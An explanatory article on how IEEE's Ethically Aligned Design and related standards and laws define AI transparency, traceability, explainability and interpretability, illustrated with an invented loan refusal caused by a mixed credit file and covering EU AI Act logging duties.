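# Definitions of AI transparency: traceability, explicability and interpretability in IEEE's Ethically Aligned Design and other standards

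## What needs defining, and who writes the definitions

In the ethics and regulation of artificial intelligence (AI), transparency is the principle that people should be able to find out how a system works or how it arrived at a particular result. It is among the most common principles in documents on AI ethics, and standards bodies and legislators also use the word, but its meaning varies. Some writers call a system transparent if an engineer can follow its computations, others if a customer receives a reason for a refusal. Others apply the word to a company that publishes what data it used.

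Three related terms add to the difficulty. Traceability is the ability to follow a result back through records to the data, versions, steps and people that produced it. Interpretability is the degree to which a person can understand a model or its output. Explicability is an ethical principle that combines intelligibility, meaning that people should be able to understand a result, with accountability, meaning that someone should have to answer for it. *Ethically Aligned Design*, the 2019 ethics guideline from the engineering association IEEE, places all three under transparency without defining them.

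### A refused loan

An invented loan application illustrates the differences. The lender uses a scorecard, a list of facts that each add or subtract a fixed number of points. Every applicant starts at 500. This one gains 60 for income, loses 80 for missed payments on earlier debts and gains 40 for years at one address, for a total of 520. The cut-off is 550, so the lender rejects the application.

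Neither side knows that the missed payments belong to another person of the same name. Such mix-ups are ordinary. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), in *What are common credit report errors that I should look for*, lists the accounts of a namesake among the things to check for, and calls the result a "mixed file". With a correct file, the same scorecard would have led to a loan:

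| Item | Points, mixed file | Points, correct file |
|---|---|---|
| Starting score | 500 | 500 |
| Income | +60 | +60 |
| Missed payments | −80 | 0 |
| Years at one address | +40 | +40 |
| Total | 520 | 600 |
| Result at a cut-off of 550 | refused | accepted |

Suppose the lender replaces the scorecard with a neural network trained on past loans. The network's output for the same mixed file is also a refusal, but no line shows a −80 that anyone could point to.

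American lenders already send letters that resemble the scorecard. In the CFPB's *Regulation B Sample Form* (2022), a model refusal letter, the lender explains that its system gives a numerical value to each item of information and that the applicant scored too few points. The lender then lists reasons, such as "insufficient credit experience" or "type of occupation", names the agency that supplied the credit file, and mentions the applicant's right to dispute errors in it. Applicants who had never missed a payment but found "missed payments" on such a list would know that something was wrong and where to complain. Without the list, they might well conclude that their income was too low.

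### How a system becomes opaque

Someone who writes a rule by hand, such as "refuse anyone with two missed payments in the past year", decides in advance what counts and by how much. For a learned model, developers choose a general form of calculation and collect examples, here past loans and whether the borrowers repaid. A training procedure then adjusts the numbers inside the calculation until its outputs fit the examples, so nobody picks the numbers one by one. A neural network can have millions of these numbers, arranged in layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies the values it receives by weights, adds up the products, applies a simple non-linear function and passes the result to the next layer.

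A model learned from data can still be easy to read. In the CFPB letter, a scorecard's point values come from analyses of many customers' repayment histories, but its simple form keeps it readable. Leslie (2019), in *Understanding artificial intelligence ethics and safety*, a guide for the British public sector, explains why with a very basic learned model, the straight line y = a + bx + ε. Here x is the known fact, y the quantity to predict, b the amount y changes for each unit of x, and ε the leftover error. The effect of x is constant (linearity) and always runs in the same direction (monotonicity). The model also has few enough inputs and interactions among them for a person to understand the whole.

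The scorecard has all of these properties. Missed payments lower the score by 80 points whatever the applicant earns, and a cleaner record never lowers it. A neural network isn't guaranteed to have any of these properties. Missed payments might lower the score a lot at one income and hardly at all at another, and that difference might depend on the applicant's address.

A system is opaque when the person concerned cannot see or understand how it works. *How the machine thinks* (Burrell, 2016) distinguishes three forms of opacity in systems that classify and rank, from spam filters to credit scoring. Companies and states may keep a system secret on purpose. People may lack the technical training to understand what they are shown. Some opacity also arises from the characteristics of machine learning algorithms and the scale at which they have to run to be useful.

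These causes of opacity call for different remedies. Even the scorecard is opaque if the lender keeps its points secret, and publishing the points fixes that. Publishing the network's weights would help much less, because the applicant could not read them without training, and an expert would still face millions of numbers, quite possibly none of which represents "missed payments".

Yet someone who holds the weights can see everything in the network. Leslie points out that a model of any size is still a closed system of operations that a computer carries out mechanically, so even a network with a hundred million parameters is transparent in this purely formal sense. But a list of the operations does not show what role each part plays in producing the result, which is usually what people want to know when they ask why. This is a practical problem for lenders. *Managing explanations* (2025),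 a paper from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), describes the growing use of AI by financial institutions and warns that deep learning models, which are neural networks with many layers, are often difficult to explain.

### What "transparent" means elsewhere

Leslie starts from two dictionary senses of "transparent". A pane of glass is transparent because one can see through it. A procedure, such as the award of a public contract, is transparent because it is open to inspection and free of secrets, so the people who run it can explain and justify it. In Leslie's account, AI ethics uses both senses. The first becomes the ability to know how and why a model behaved as it did in a specific context. The second becomes a requirement that the people who built and used the system be able to show that the process and the result were ethically permissible, fair and safe.

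The loan case shows that a system can be transparent in one sense but not the other. The scorecard is easy to understand, but the refusal is still unjustified because the lender counted a stranger's debts. Conversely, a lender might document how it chose its network, test it for discrimination and open all its records to inspection, while nobody can say why this applicant got this result. Leslie therefore asks a project team to justify the process, explain the result in plain language, and then justify the result in light of that explanation. That is a lot for the word "transparency" to cover, and there are already several related terms. Within a few lines, Leslie connects the sense of being able to see how a system works with interpretability, intelligibility and explicability.

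Computer scientists also use the word in almost the opposite sense. Turilli and Floridi (2009), in *The ethics of information transparency*, observe that in business ethics and information management "transparency" refers to the visibility of information that somebody has chosen to disclose, while in computer science a process is transparent when the user does not notice it. They call the two meanings irreconcilable. Both plausibly come from glass, since a person looking through a clean window sees the garden and does not notice the window. In practice, an applicant who fills in a web form and never learns that a program scored it has dealt with a system that is transparent in the programmer's sense but opaque in the ethicist's.

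### Guidelines, standards and laws

Anyone can issue an ethics guideline, including companies, ministries, professional associations and groups of volunteers. Nobody has to follow it, and an organisation that departs from it usually risks only criticism. *Ethically Aligned Design* is one such guideline. According to a notice in the document, the views are those of its authors and do not necessarily reflect IEEE's official policy. The board of IEEE's standards arm offers the text to businesses, governments and the public "for consideration and guidance".

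A recognised body must adopt a technical standard through a formal procedure. The European Union (2024), in Regulation 1025/2012, defines a standard as a technical specification that such a body has adopted for repeated or continuous application, "with which compliance is not compulsory". The American National Standards Institute (ANSI, 2022) reproduces the World Trade Organization's almost identically worded definition in a handbook. Standards are therefore voluntary too, although ANSI notes that people often confuse them with mandatory technical regulations. Unlike a guideline, a standard is formally adopted, and it often has requirements that an assessor can check. A firm that fails to meet them cannot truthfully claim conformity, and it may lose a certificate or a customer who required one.

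Legislatures and other public authorities make laws, which bind everyone within their scope. A course text on trade law from the Jean Monnet Program (2025) distinguishes technical regulations from standards by whether compliance is mandatory. A product that fails a technical regulation may not be sold, but one that departs from a standard may be. However, a legislature can make a voluntary standard binding by requiring it in a statute.

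In *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union summarises an Austrian dispute similar to the loan case. A mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract on the basis of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. An Austrian court found that the firm had infringed the EU's General Data Protection Regulation by failing to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved". Another Austrian court, which had to enforce that decision, then asked the Court of Justice what the firm must do in practice.

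The Court of Justice answered that the customer must be able to understand which personal data the firm used and how. Merely handing over an algorithm does not meet this duty. It may be appropriate to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result. The lender in the invented case could say, "With no missed payments on file, you would have scored 600." If the firm claims trade secrecy, it must give the allegedly protected information to the supervisory authority or the court, which then balances the interests on each side. By contrast, an applicant could not sue a lender merely for ignoring *Ethically Aligned Design*.

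Much of the vocabulary comes from a few organisations. IEEE, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, is a professional association with members in more than 160 countries, and its Standards Association developed the Wi-Fi standards, as notes Winfield (2016), who co-chaired the committee on general principles for Ethically Aligned Design. The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission publish joint international standards as ISO/IEC. NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is a US government agency that issues voluntary guidance on AI. The same organisation can publish different kinds of document. The IEEE Standards Association, for example, produced both Ethically Aligned Design, which is an ethics guideline, and IEEE 7001, a technical standard on transparency.

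### What a definition has to settle

If the lender says its lending is transparent, the applicant still needs to know what the lender makes visible, to whom, and for what purpose.

The lender could show the points or weights, the data in the file, the reasons for the refusal, or the procedure by which it approved the model. Turilli and Floridi argue that disclosure must include details of how the information was produced. Their example is financial statements whose readers cannot tell how the company collected, correlated or interpreted the figures. The entry "missed payments" has the same weakness. It matches the credit file, and the applicant may well see that it is wrong, but explaining the mistake requires knowing how the agency matched names to debts.

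Different people also need different information. An engineer with access to every weight might find no fault in the network, since it could be working correctly from a file that contains false information. The applicant needs the reason for the refusal and the entry behind it, not the weights. A regulator who suspects discrimination would want the results for thousands of applicants, since a single refusal would reveal little.

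Turilli and Floridi hold that transparency is not an ethical principle in itself but "pro-ethical", meaning that it can help or impair other principles. Accountability, safety and informed consent depend on disclosure, while privacy and anonymity restrict it, and false, partial or excessive information can damage any of them. These principles conflict in the case of the mixed file. To prove the mistake, the applicant might ask for the full record of missed payments, but that record contains the debts of another person, who has not agreed to disclose them. If the purpose of disclosure is to correct the error, the agency can confirm that the debts are not the applicant's and withhold the rest.

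## What the IEEE guideline says, in its three versions

*Ethically Aligned Design* is fairly specific about who needs transparency and why, but much vaguer about what those people should be able to see. Revisions introduced some of this vagueness. Volunteers wrote the guideline and published Version 1 in December 2016, Version 2 in December 2017 and the First Edition in 2019. Despite its name, the First Edition is the latest of the three. IEEE lists it as active, and a commercial catalogue of standards marks IEEE's 2019 text as "most current".

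The volunteers belonged to the IEEE Global Initiative, whose committees each wrote a chapter. More than a hundred people from AI, law, philosophy and policy contributed to Version 1. In that version, IEEE calls the proposals "candidate recommendations" to make clear that they are not final, and warns that committee members may not have agreed on all the content. It also states, in capital letters, that the document is not an IEEE standard, and Version 2 carries the same notice. By 2019 IEEE had dropped the word "candidate", but the recommendations were still only guidance. Nobody can certify a lender's system against the transparency principle. IEEE 7001, the formal standard that grew out of a recommendation in the principle, serves that purpose.

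### One test and three added words

All three versions define a system as transparent if it is possible to discover how and why it made a given decision or, for a robot, why it behaved as it did. Version 1 gives only this definition. Version 2, published a year later, adds that the term transparency "also addresses" the concepts of traceability, explicability and interpretability. The First Edition keeps that sentence but replaces "explicability" with "explainability".

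| | Version 1 | Version 2 | First Edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | December 2016 | December 2017 | 2019 |
| Name for the technology | AI/AS (artificial intelligence and autonomous systems) | A/IS (autonomous and intelligent systems) | A/IS |
| Test of transparency | One can discover how and why the system decided | The same | The same |
| Related words | None | Traceability, explicability, interpretability | Traceability, explainability, interpretability |
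| Demand that the basis of a decision "always be discoverable" | No | No | Yes |
| Warning that some tasks "may defy simple explanation" | No | No | Yes |

The principle lists the three words without defining or distinguishing them. This is a little surprising, given that IEEE explains in an endnote to the First Edition that it avoids "AI" as far as possible because the term is vague.

The test also doesn't specify who must be able to make the discovery. This hardly matters for the scorecard, because anyone can read it. But an engineer could follow every multiplication in the neural network, and so discover *how* the refusal came about, without being able to tell anyone *why*. *Ethically Aligned Design* partly addresses this by noting that the level of transparency will necessarily differ between stakeholders, meaning anyone with a reason to need information about the system. The test therefore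 makes sense only after someone has specified who must make the discovery.

Smaller changes also affect the meaning. In Version 1, IEEE worries that users will not understand a system's capabilities and limitations, while in the First Edition it worries that they will not understand the system's actions. A loan applicant understands an action if they know that the entry "missed payments" caused the refusal, and a limitation if they know that the lender often confuses people with common names. The later wording is closer to the test, which concerns single decisions, but the earlier wording covered something people would want to know before applying.

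The 2019 version of *Ethically Aligned Design* also acknowledges that transparency costs money and may take a significant portion of the resources needed to develop a system. It calls transparency a requirement for policy and lawmaking as well as for technology.

### Where else the words appear

Version 1 briefly defines traceability, but under another principle, Human Benefit. IEEE writes there that if a system causes harm, it must always be possible to discover the root cause, and adds the word "traceability" in brackets with a reference to the transparency principle. This is narrower than the general ability to follow a result back through records, because it applies only after harm. It would cover the applicant who was refused a loan because of a namesake's debts. But if the same mix-up had given someone with a bad record a loan based on a stranger's good one, there would be no harm to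 trace until the borrower defaulted.

In the corresponding passage under Human Rights, the First Edition calls for governance frameworks that "ensure traceability" but no longer defines the word. Between 2016 and 2019, IEEE added traceability to the transparency principle and removed its only definition in the general principles.

"Explainability" also appears outside the principle, in the First Edition's opening framework, where IEEE calls for validation and verification processes, "including aspects of explainability", that could lead to better auditing and to certification. Explanations there are meant for auditors, whereas most people would associate them with users. "Interpretability" does not appear elsewhere in the chapter on general principles.

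The First Edition's principle gives no reason for replacing "explicability" with "explainability". IEEE invited public feedback on Version 2 and posted the comments unedited, apart from formatting, while the committees reviewed them for the next version, but crediting the change to any of these comments would be a guess. The simplest guess is that the drafters were tidying the wording and "explainability" was the more familiar term. The two terms are not quite equivalent, since explicability as an ethical principle includes accountability. But the First Edition has a separate principle for accountability, so the guideline as a whole lost little by the change.

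### The glossary of October 2017

Two months before Version 2 appeared, the Initiative issued a glossary that might have supplied the missing definitions. Jordan, Day and Ingram (2017) compiled *A Glossary for Discussion of Ethics of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* to make the vocabulary of IEEE's committees consistent. They asked committee chairs to nominate key terms, searched journal literature from 1970 to 2017 for definitions, and chose mainly the broadest or those most cited by other authors. Each term has five columns, for ordinary language, the computational disciplines, engineering, government with policy and the social sciences, and ethics and philosophy. Where they found no suitable definition, the cell contains only "We welcome recommendations!"

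In the entry on transparency, that line appears under computing and engineering, the only two disciplines without a definition. The ordinary-language column gives a dictionary definition, roughly "easily seen through or understood". The ethics column quotes Turilli and Floridi's argument that transparency is not itself an ethical principle. The policy column describes a process in which someone requests information and receives it in full, without distortion, within the limits of public law, and in a form that allows a rational decision.

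The policy definition could also lead to a different verdict on the lender. Suppose the applicant asks for information and the lender hands over the credit file and a plain account of how it approved its network. That answer might well be complete and honest, and enough for the applicant to spot the stranger's debts. But the system would still fail the test in *Ethically Aligned Design*, because nobody could discover why the network rejected the application.

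Jordan and colleagues have no entry for the three added words, traceability, explicability and interpretability, or for explainability. The closest entry is on expert systems, programs that apply knowledge and rules of thumb gathered from human specialists. One definition quoted there lists an "explanation facility" among the nine components of such a program. Entries for the three words would not have settled their meaning anyway, since Jordan and colleagues warn that their definitions are "not meant to be definitive" and offer them as possibilities for the committees to discuss.

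### Five groups and three mechanisms

The guideline's examples are more informative than its vocabulary. The principle names five groups that need transparency, and the recommendation after it describes three mechanisms for providing it. The table lists them as they appear in the First Edition. The last column is an interpretation, because IEEE does not link the mechanisms to any of the three words.

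| Group | What the group needs | Mechanism | Closest word (interpretation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | What the system is doing and why | A "why-did-you-do-that" button | Explainability |
| Creators, including certifiers | The system's processes and input data | The algorithms and how they have been verified | Interpretability, in part |
| Accident investigators | No need stated beyond "if accidents occur" | Secure storage of sensor data and internal states, like a flight recorder | Traceability |
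| People in the legal process | Information for evidence and decisions | None named | Depends on the dispute |
| The public | Confidence in the technology | None named | None |

The button is for users of care and household robots. When a user presses it, the robot explains what it has just done. The equivalent on a lender's website would be a link beside the refusal that might show "missed payments on file". This is explainability in the ordinary sense of giving an account that a particular person can understand.

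However, the recommendation does not require the account to be faithful, meaning that it names the factors that produced the result. A program that answered every press with "your income was too low" would still have a working button. Applicants would not learn about the missed payments and would have no reason to check their credit file. Someone therefore needs to be able to compare the button's answers with what the system actually did.

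Under the IEEE guideline, certifiers are to receive the algorithms and an account of how these have been verified. This provision comes closest to interpretability, because it opens the system's workings to inspection. But the fit is poor, since access to a neural network's weights would not make them understandable.

Verification doesn't require understanding either. One of the definitions that Jordan and colleagues collected describes it as confirming that a conceptual model has been correctly translated into a working program that uses the correct input data. An assessor could confirm that the lender's code trains and runs the network as the engineers specified and still not know what the network has learned about addresses. The guideline offers less practical help with interpretability than with the other two added words.

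The flight recorder matches its word best. It would give investigators a protected record of what the system sensed and what state it was in, which they need to work back to a root cause. The lender's version would store the credit file as it arrived, the version of the model, the time and the resulting score. With these records, an investigator could show that the file already contained the missed payments when the lender received it, and rule out a typing error at the lender's office. To find out how a stranger's debts got into the file, the investigator would also need the credit agency's records, because a recorder inside one system can trace a result only as far back as the data that system received. This problem hardly arises in the First Edition's example, a robot that collects its own data through sensors.

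The guideline gives no mechanism for courts or the public. A court could use the investigator's or the certifier's records, depending on what the parties dispute. In Version 1, IEEE says that the public should also be able to learn something about technologies as disruptive as driverless cars, so that people come to trust them. That trust is harder to link to traceability, explicability or interpretability, because people might get it from published accident figures, which involve none of the three.

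The First Edition (2019) gives shorter reasons than Version 1 (2016). In Version 1, users were to have "a simple way" of understanding the system, and investigators were to be able to understand the internal process that led to an accident. The First Edition lacks both phrases. It also counts certifiers, formerly a separate group, among the creators, which is awkward for anyone who wants certification to be an independent check. But certifiers are now to see the input data as well as the processes. This is an improvement in the loan case, where the scorecard's process is faultless and the error is in the data.

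None of the five groups is for people about whom a system makes decisions, so the refused applicant does not fit easily into any of them. The scoring system's user is arguably the loan officer, although the First Edition mentions users' difficulty with systems they "interact" with, which might cover someone who fills in a web form. Its introduction to the general principles also refers to "affected parties".

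Even "stakeholder" changes meaning from place to place. The executive summary of Version 2 defines stakeholders as those involved in the research, design, manufacture or messaging around these systems, which is nearly the same definition that Version 1 gave for "technologist". That definition excludes accident investigators, judges and ordinary users, though the transparency principle is largely about them. This is probably another careless substitution, and it is a reason not to rely too much on any single word in the guideline.

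### What "also addresses" could mean

"Addresses" is an unusual verb for a definition, which would normally use "means" or "includes". The sentence can be read in at least three ways.

The history of the text does not support treating traceability, explainability and interpretability as parts of transparency, all of which a system must have to count as transparent. Under that reading, a lender who kept perfect records but could not explain a refusal would fail. The match between three mechanisms and three words seems to support the reading, but Version 1 already had the five groups and the three mechanisms, in nearly the same form, before the words were added. The mechanisms therefore cannot have been derived from the words, and the 2019 version introduces the mechanisms as "including but not limited to" these cases.

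Writers who mean that transparency has parts tend to use a plainer verb. PANELFIT's *Ethical and legal issues*, a page of guidance on AI, says that the transparency requirement of the European Union's expert group "embeds" three principles: traceability, explainability and communication. It describes each one separately. Traceability, for instance, requires documenting the datasets and processes behind a decision, and it makes both auditing and explanation easier. IEEE's principle contains nothing comparable.

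Or the words might be near-synonyms, and the sentence a note telling readers from other fields that what they call traceability or interpretability comes under this heading. The change from "explicability" to "explainability" fits this reading quite well, since the drafters changed nothing else in the list and apparently saw no difference in meaning. But the mechanisms serve different purposes. A lender could log every application for ten years without giving any applicant a reason for its decision. Some of the drafters clearly saw the difference, since Version 1's chapter on embedding values gives "explanations or inspection capabilities" as two examples of how a system can make its behaviour transparent.

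A third possibility is that "also" is meant literally. Transparency would then mean being able to discover how and why a system decided, and the principle would also cover some further concerns. This reading fits traceability, which was under another principle in Version 1, with a cross-reference, but not explainability, because transparency would already include discovering *why*.

No reading works for all three words, but the most defensible is that the drafters use transparency as a loose heading for several neighbouring concepts, which overlap with the test to different degrees. Larsson and Heintz (2020), in *Transparency in artificial intelligence*, also treat the word broadly. They call transparency a multifaceted concept used in many disciplines, and they prefer "transparency in AI", which they consider a partly contested but useful notion, to the narrower "algorithmic transparency".

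If the loose reading is right, writers should be careful when citing the guideline. Saying that transparency "encompasses" traceability, explainability and interpretability for IEEE treats the three as parts of transparency, which turns an ambiguous sentence into a three-part definition. Nor can a lender cite this principle to claim that it satisfies IEEE's definition of explainability, because the principle doesn't define the term.

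### "Always discoverable"

The First Edition's transparency principle begins, "The basis of a particular A/IS decision should always be discoverable." In Version 1, IEEE had only asked how to ensure that systems are transparent. But two paragraphs later in the First Edition, IEEE concedes that a task a system performs "in a non-deterministic manner" may have no simple explanation.

A non-deterministic system can give different results for the same input, for example because a random number enters the calculation. This is a strange reason for a system to be hard to explain. Once trained, the lender's network would normally be deterministic, so the same file would be refused every time, yet the refusal would still be hard to explain. A lender that drew lots among equally good applicants would be using a non-deterministic procedure, but one that is easy to follow, and a record of the draw would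 be enough for discoverability. Ethically Aligned Design may have used "non-deterministic" loosely for systems that learn. Its next paragraph gives better reasons, namely the complexity of the technology and the non-intuitive way in which it may operate.

The demand and the concession are compatible if "discoverable" does not mean "simple to explain". An investigator with stored data and several months might establish the basis of a decision that nobody could explain to a customer in two lines. On this reading, "always" means that an inquiry can always succeed, and the concession limits only what users can expect from the button. Users are still promised less than in Version 1, which offered them a simple way to understand what the system was doing.

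Another passage, under the principle on competence, is harder to reconcile with "always". In it, IEEE warns that machine learning might not leave a clear record of the steps that led a system to its current state, and that even where a record exists, the system's operators might lack access to it or the expertise to read it. Investigators, at least, can be given the access and expertise they need, but if there is no record, it may be impossible for anyone to discover the basis of some decisions.

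The guideline offers a partial remedy under accountability, where IEEE recommends registration and record-keeping systems so that it is always possible to find out who is legally responsible. Creators and operators should register key parameters, including the intended use, the training data, the algorithms, the features of the model and the goals it was optimised for. With such a register, an expert could in principle retrain the lender's network and test how its decisions depend on the data. That would help considerably, but the expert would still be investigating how the network came to be, and might not find a reason for refusing this applicant.

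The accountability principle requires an "unambiguous rationale" for decisions. The guideline's summary list says "all decisions", while the heading of the principle itself leaves out "all". Both versions are stricter than discoverability, because the basis of a decision can be discoverable even when there is more than one honest way to state the rationale. Suppose the network would have accepted the applicant with a clean record, and also with the same debts but a higher income. Then "because of the missed payments" and "because the income was too low for someone with missed payments" are both true explanations of the rejection.

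The principle doesn't specify whether "always" is a strict requirement or an aspiration. Ethically Aligned Design describes its recommendations as partly aspirational, but it also calls the general principles imperatives. A strict requirement would bar a lender from using any network whose loan refusals nobody can account for, however accurate it is, while an aspiration would let the lender use the network and try to do better.

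The recommendation below it points towards the milder view, because IEEE calls for standards with "measurable, testable levels of transparency", and levels make sense only if a system can be more or less transparent. The lender with the scorecard could meet even the literal demand by showing the applicant four numbers and a cut-off, but the lender with the network would have to argue about which level is enough, and for whom.

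## Traceability: following a result back to its sources

Manufacturers used the word "traceability" long before it appeared in AI ethics. If a brake failed or a customer fell ill, they had to find the faulty batch. ISO 9000, the vocabulary of international quality management, defines traceability as the "ability to trace the history, application or location of an object", according to *traceability*, a glossary entry from the Serbian standards institute (ISS). For a product, this can include the origin of its parts, how it was processed and where it went after delivery. In measurement science, the word instead refers to a chain of calibrations linking an instrument to a reference. To avoid confusion, chemists use a longer term for the ISO 9000 sense, as in the title of IUPAC's *object traceability*.

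Software engineers use "traceability" for links between requirements, code and tests. Suppose the lender's specification requires the program to subtract 80 points for missed payments. An engineer should be able to go from that requirement to the line of code that subtracts the points, then to the test that checks the line, and back again. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (Azarang, 2026) quotes the software standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 12207, which defines traceability as the degree to which one can establish a relationship between such items. The paper also quotes a stricter definition, which requires each element of a product to establish "its reason for existing".

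In AI, traceability means following a result back through records, a meaning that draws on both fields. An engineer's memory of which model was running in March does not count as a record.

The ISO 9000 definition also covers tracing forwards, from a source to everything it reached. In the loan case, once the credit agency finds a stranger's debts in the applicant's file, it should be able to list every lender that received the file, much as a food company traces a batch it has to recall.

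### How the system was built and how it decided

A lender that uses a neural network to assess applicants needs one build record for the network and a decision record for each applicant. The build record covers the training data and its source, the labels, the training runs, the versions and the approvals. The decision record covers the input, the model version that processed it, the output, and what a person then did with it.

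*AI trustworthiness framework*, a draft standard on logging from the European Committee for Standardization (CEN), includes both meanings. It defines traceability as the ability to trace "the AI system and its history". One note extends this to how people specified, developed, tested, operated and retired the system. Another defines traceability specifically for the EU's AI Act as the ability to use automatic logs to reconstruct how the system was functioning.

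An investigator usually needs both records. In *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) imagine a bank whose chatbot recommends a mortgage that does not suit the customer's income. The bank has to find out which model version, prompt templates and settings were in use at the time, who approved the deployment, and whether anyone had made an emergency fix. In many companies this information is scattered across configuration files, tracking tools and email threads. Ojewale and colleagues propose a single chronological ledger that shows any tampering and lists approvals and waivers alongside technical events.

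The version identifier connects a decision record to the build record, so a wrong identifier makes both much less useful. Azarang distinguishes labels, such as "version 7", from digests, which are short codes computed from a file's contents. If the file changes, so does its digest, while a label stays the same until someone updates it. In one software operation Azarang describes, every digest was correct but the release label had been wrong for twelve releases in a row.

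### Reconstructing the refusal

Suppose the refused applicant complains, and an investigator can see the records of the lender, the credit agency and the bank that reported the missed payments. The investigator starts from the letter and works backwards. The case and the entries below are invented.

| Step | Record | Contents | What the investigator learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Refusal letter | Application number and date | Which decision to look up |
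| 2 | Lender's decision log | Score 520, cut-off 550, no human review | The refusal was automatic |
| 3 | Lender's model register | Scorecard version, its points, name of the approver | −80 is the approved value for missed payments |
| 4 | Stored input | Credit file as received, time, agency's reference number | The missed payments were in the file on arrival |
| 5 | Agency's matching log | Names matched, dates of birth not compared | How the debts got into the file |
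| 6 | Reporting bank's account record | Same name, different date of birth | The debts belong to someone else |

No mistake appears in steps 1 to 4. An investigator who stopped there would rightly conclude that the lender had scored the file correctly, but would miss the mistake, which appears only at step 5, in another company's records.

A correct explanation of the score would not reveal that the missed payments were someone else's. "You lost 80 points for missed payments" names the factor that led to the refusal, but assumes that the payments were the applicant's. The applicant may well dispute this, but has only their own word to set against the file until someone traces the entry to its origin.

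If the lender used the neural network, step 3 would produce a file of weights instead of a table of points, but steps 4 to 6 would stay the same. The investigator could therefore find the mix-up without understanding the network. The false debts may not have caused the refusal, but the investigator could check by running the same version on a corrected file.

The build record becomes important if the investigator suspects the network itself. An agency that has mixed up people with the same name for years has probably supplied some wrong histories for past borrowers too, and the lender may have trained its network on them. To check, the investigator needs to know exactly which data went into which training run. The appliedAI Institute's *record keeping* guidance recommends a unique identifier for each dataset and each run, so that someone can reconstruct how a model was built. According to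 PANELFIT's summary of the EU expert group's guidance, this kind of documentation makes it possible to find out why a decision was wrong and to prevent a repetition.

A trace doesn't show whether the people in it acted well. Step 3 shows who approved the scorecard, but not whether they had good grounds. Azarang uses a separate word, "justifiability", for whether there was enough evidence at the time to release a system.

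### The ethical black box

Winfield and Jirotka proposed in 2017 that robots should carry an "ethical black box", the equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder. *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) describes what it might store in Pepper, a humanoid social robot. The box would continuously record what the sensors detect, the commands sent to the motors, the joints' actual positions, and the AI's high-level decisions. Ideally it would keep both the raw sound from the microphones and the speech recogniser's transcript.

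This apparent duplication would let an investigator tell whether a robot misheard an instruction or transcribed it correctly and then did the wrong thing. Comparing commands with joint positions could similarly reveal a jammed arm. The lender could likewise store both the credit file and the values its program extracted from it.

Some experimental robots also have an "ethical governor", a component that checks planned actions against ethical rules. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) argues that if the box recorded the governor's internal states just before an accident, an investigator could discover "exactly why" the robot decided wrongly. That is plausible if the governor follows explicit rules, because each state then has a meaning. An investigator would probably learn much less from the internal states of a neural network.

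The box is for people who investigate accidents and near misses, and the robot's owner may never look at its contents. *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes a mock accident staged with volunteers. The investigators interviewed the exoskeleton's wearer and the witnesses, and considered their testimony alongside the logged data. They needed both because a recorder inside a machine can't capture what a bystander saw or what the wearer was trying to do.

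The proposal left open which data to record, how often, over what period, and how to protect privacy. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) offered a first draft of an open standard for discussion. The *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (2022) still describes what to record and where to store it as difficult design decisions.

### Logging duties in the EU AI Act

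The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires logging for "high-risk" systems. These include systems used for credit assessment, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The European Commission's *Article 12* page says that high-risk systems must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" over their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system both after its release and in use.

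The same logs may help reconstruct a decision to refuse one person, but that is not among these purposes. Article 12 sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd, so it sets none for lenders. Logs for biometric identification must cover the period of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result.

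CEN's draft interprets traceability under Article 12 as a "sufficient account" of how the system was functioning. The account is sufficient if an authority or the provider (the company that develops the system or has it developed under its own name) can verify that the system matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. The lender's network would pass, because the right version did its intended job, although the file it used was false. So a lender could probably comply without being able to show where the missed payments came from.

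Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. Financial institutions must keep them with the documentation that financial services law already requires. Six months may be too short for someone who discovers a mixed file only when they next apply for a loan. CEN's draft is stricter where harm is irreversible, requiring logs to be kept until someone can identify and attribute the harm.

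Neither article applies yet. Both were due to take effect in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, including credit assessment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. Systems already on the market before the relevant date are subject to the articles only if their design later changes significantly, but providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even without such a change. A private lender that introduces its network in November 2027 and makes no significant design changes could therefore avoid these duties for years.

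Late technical standards were one reason for the delay. ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on AI system logging, is supposed to supply much of the missing detail. In the draft that went to a vote in November 2025, which is also CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a log can contain inputs, outputs, decisions, errors and human annotations. The clause on traceability begins with timestamps, and log entries should, where feasible, follow the order of events. Logging functions must also allow events to be linked, but only if this is necessary to manage risk, relevant to the system's purpose and technically feasible.

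In June, Smith (2026) reported in *Two standards, one architecture* that ISO/IEC 24970 had reached the final-draft stage and that CEN's companion standard was out for comment. On its project page, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the German standards institute DIN dates the international text 2026 but still marks the European version as a final draft.

### Unreadable logs, unrepeatable runs and agents

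Suppose the lender logs every multiplication its network performs for every application. Nobody could understand such a log, but the refusal might still be traceable. If the log identifies the credit file, the model version and the time, an investigator can trace the refusal back to all three, and only the calculation remains opaque. But if the entries have no identifiers, or nobody remembers what "field 17" stands for, the investigator can't trace the refusal, however complete the log is. The draft of ISO/IEC 24970 treats traceability and interpretability as separate qualities, and calls for log entries that ensure "traceability, interpretability and data integrity".

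A non-deterministic system, such as a chatbot that picks its words partly at random, may never repeat a run exactly. Its results can still be traced from records made at the time, just as investigators rely on flight recorders because they can't repeat a plane crash.

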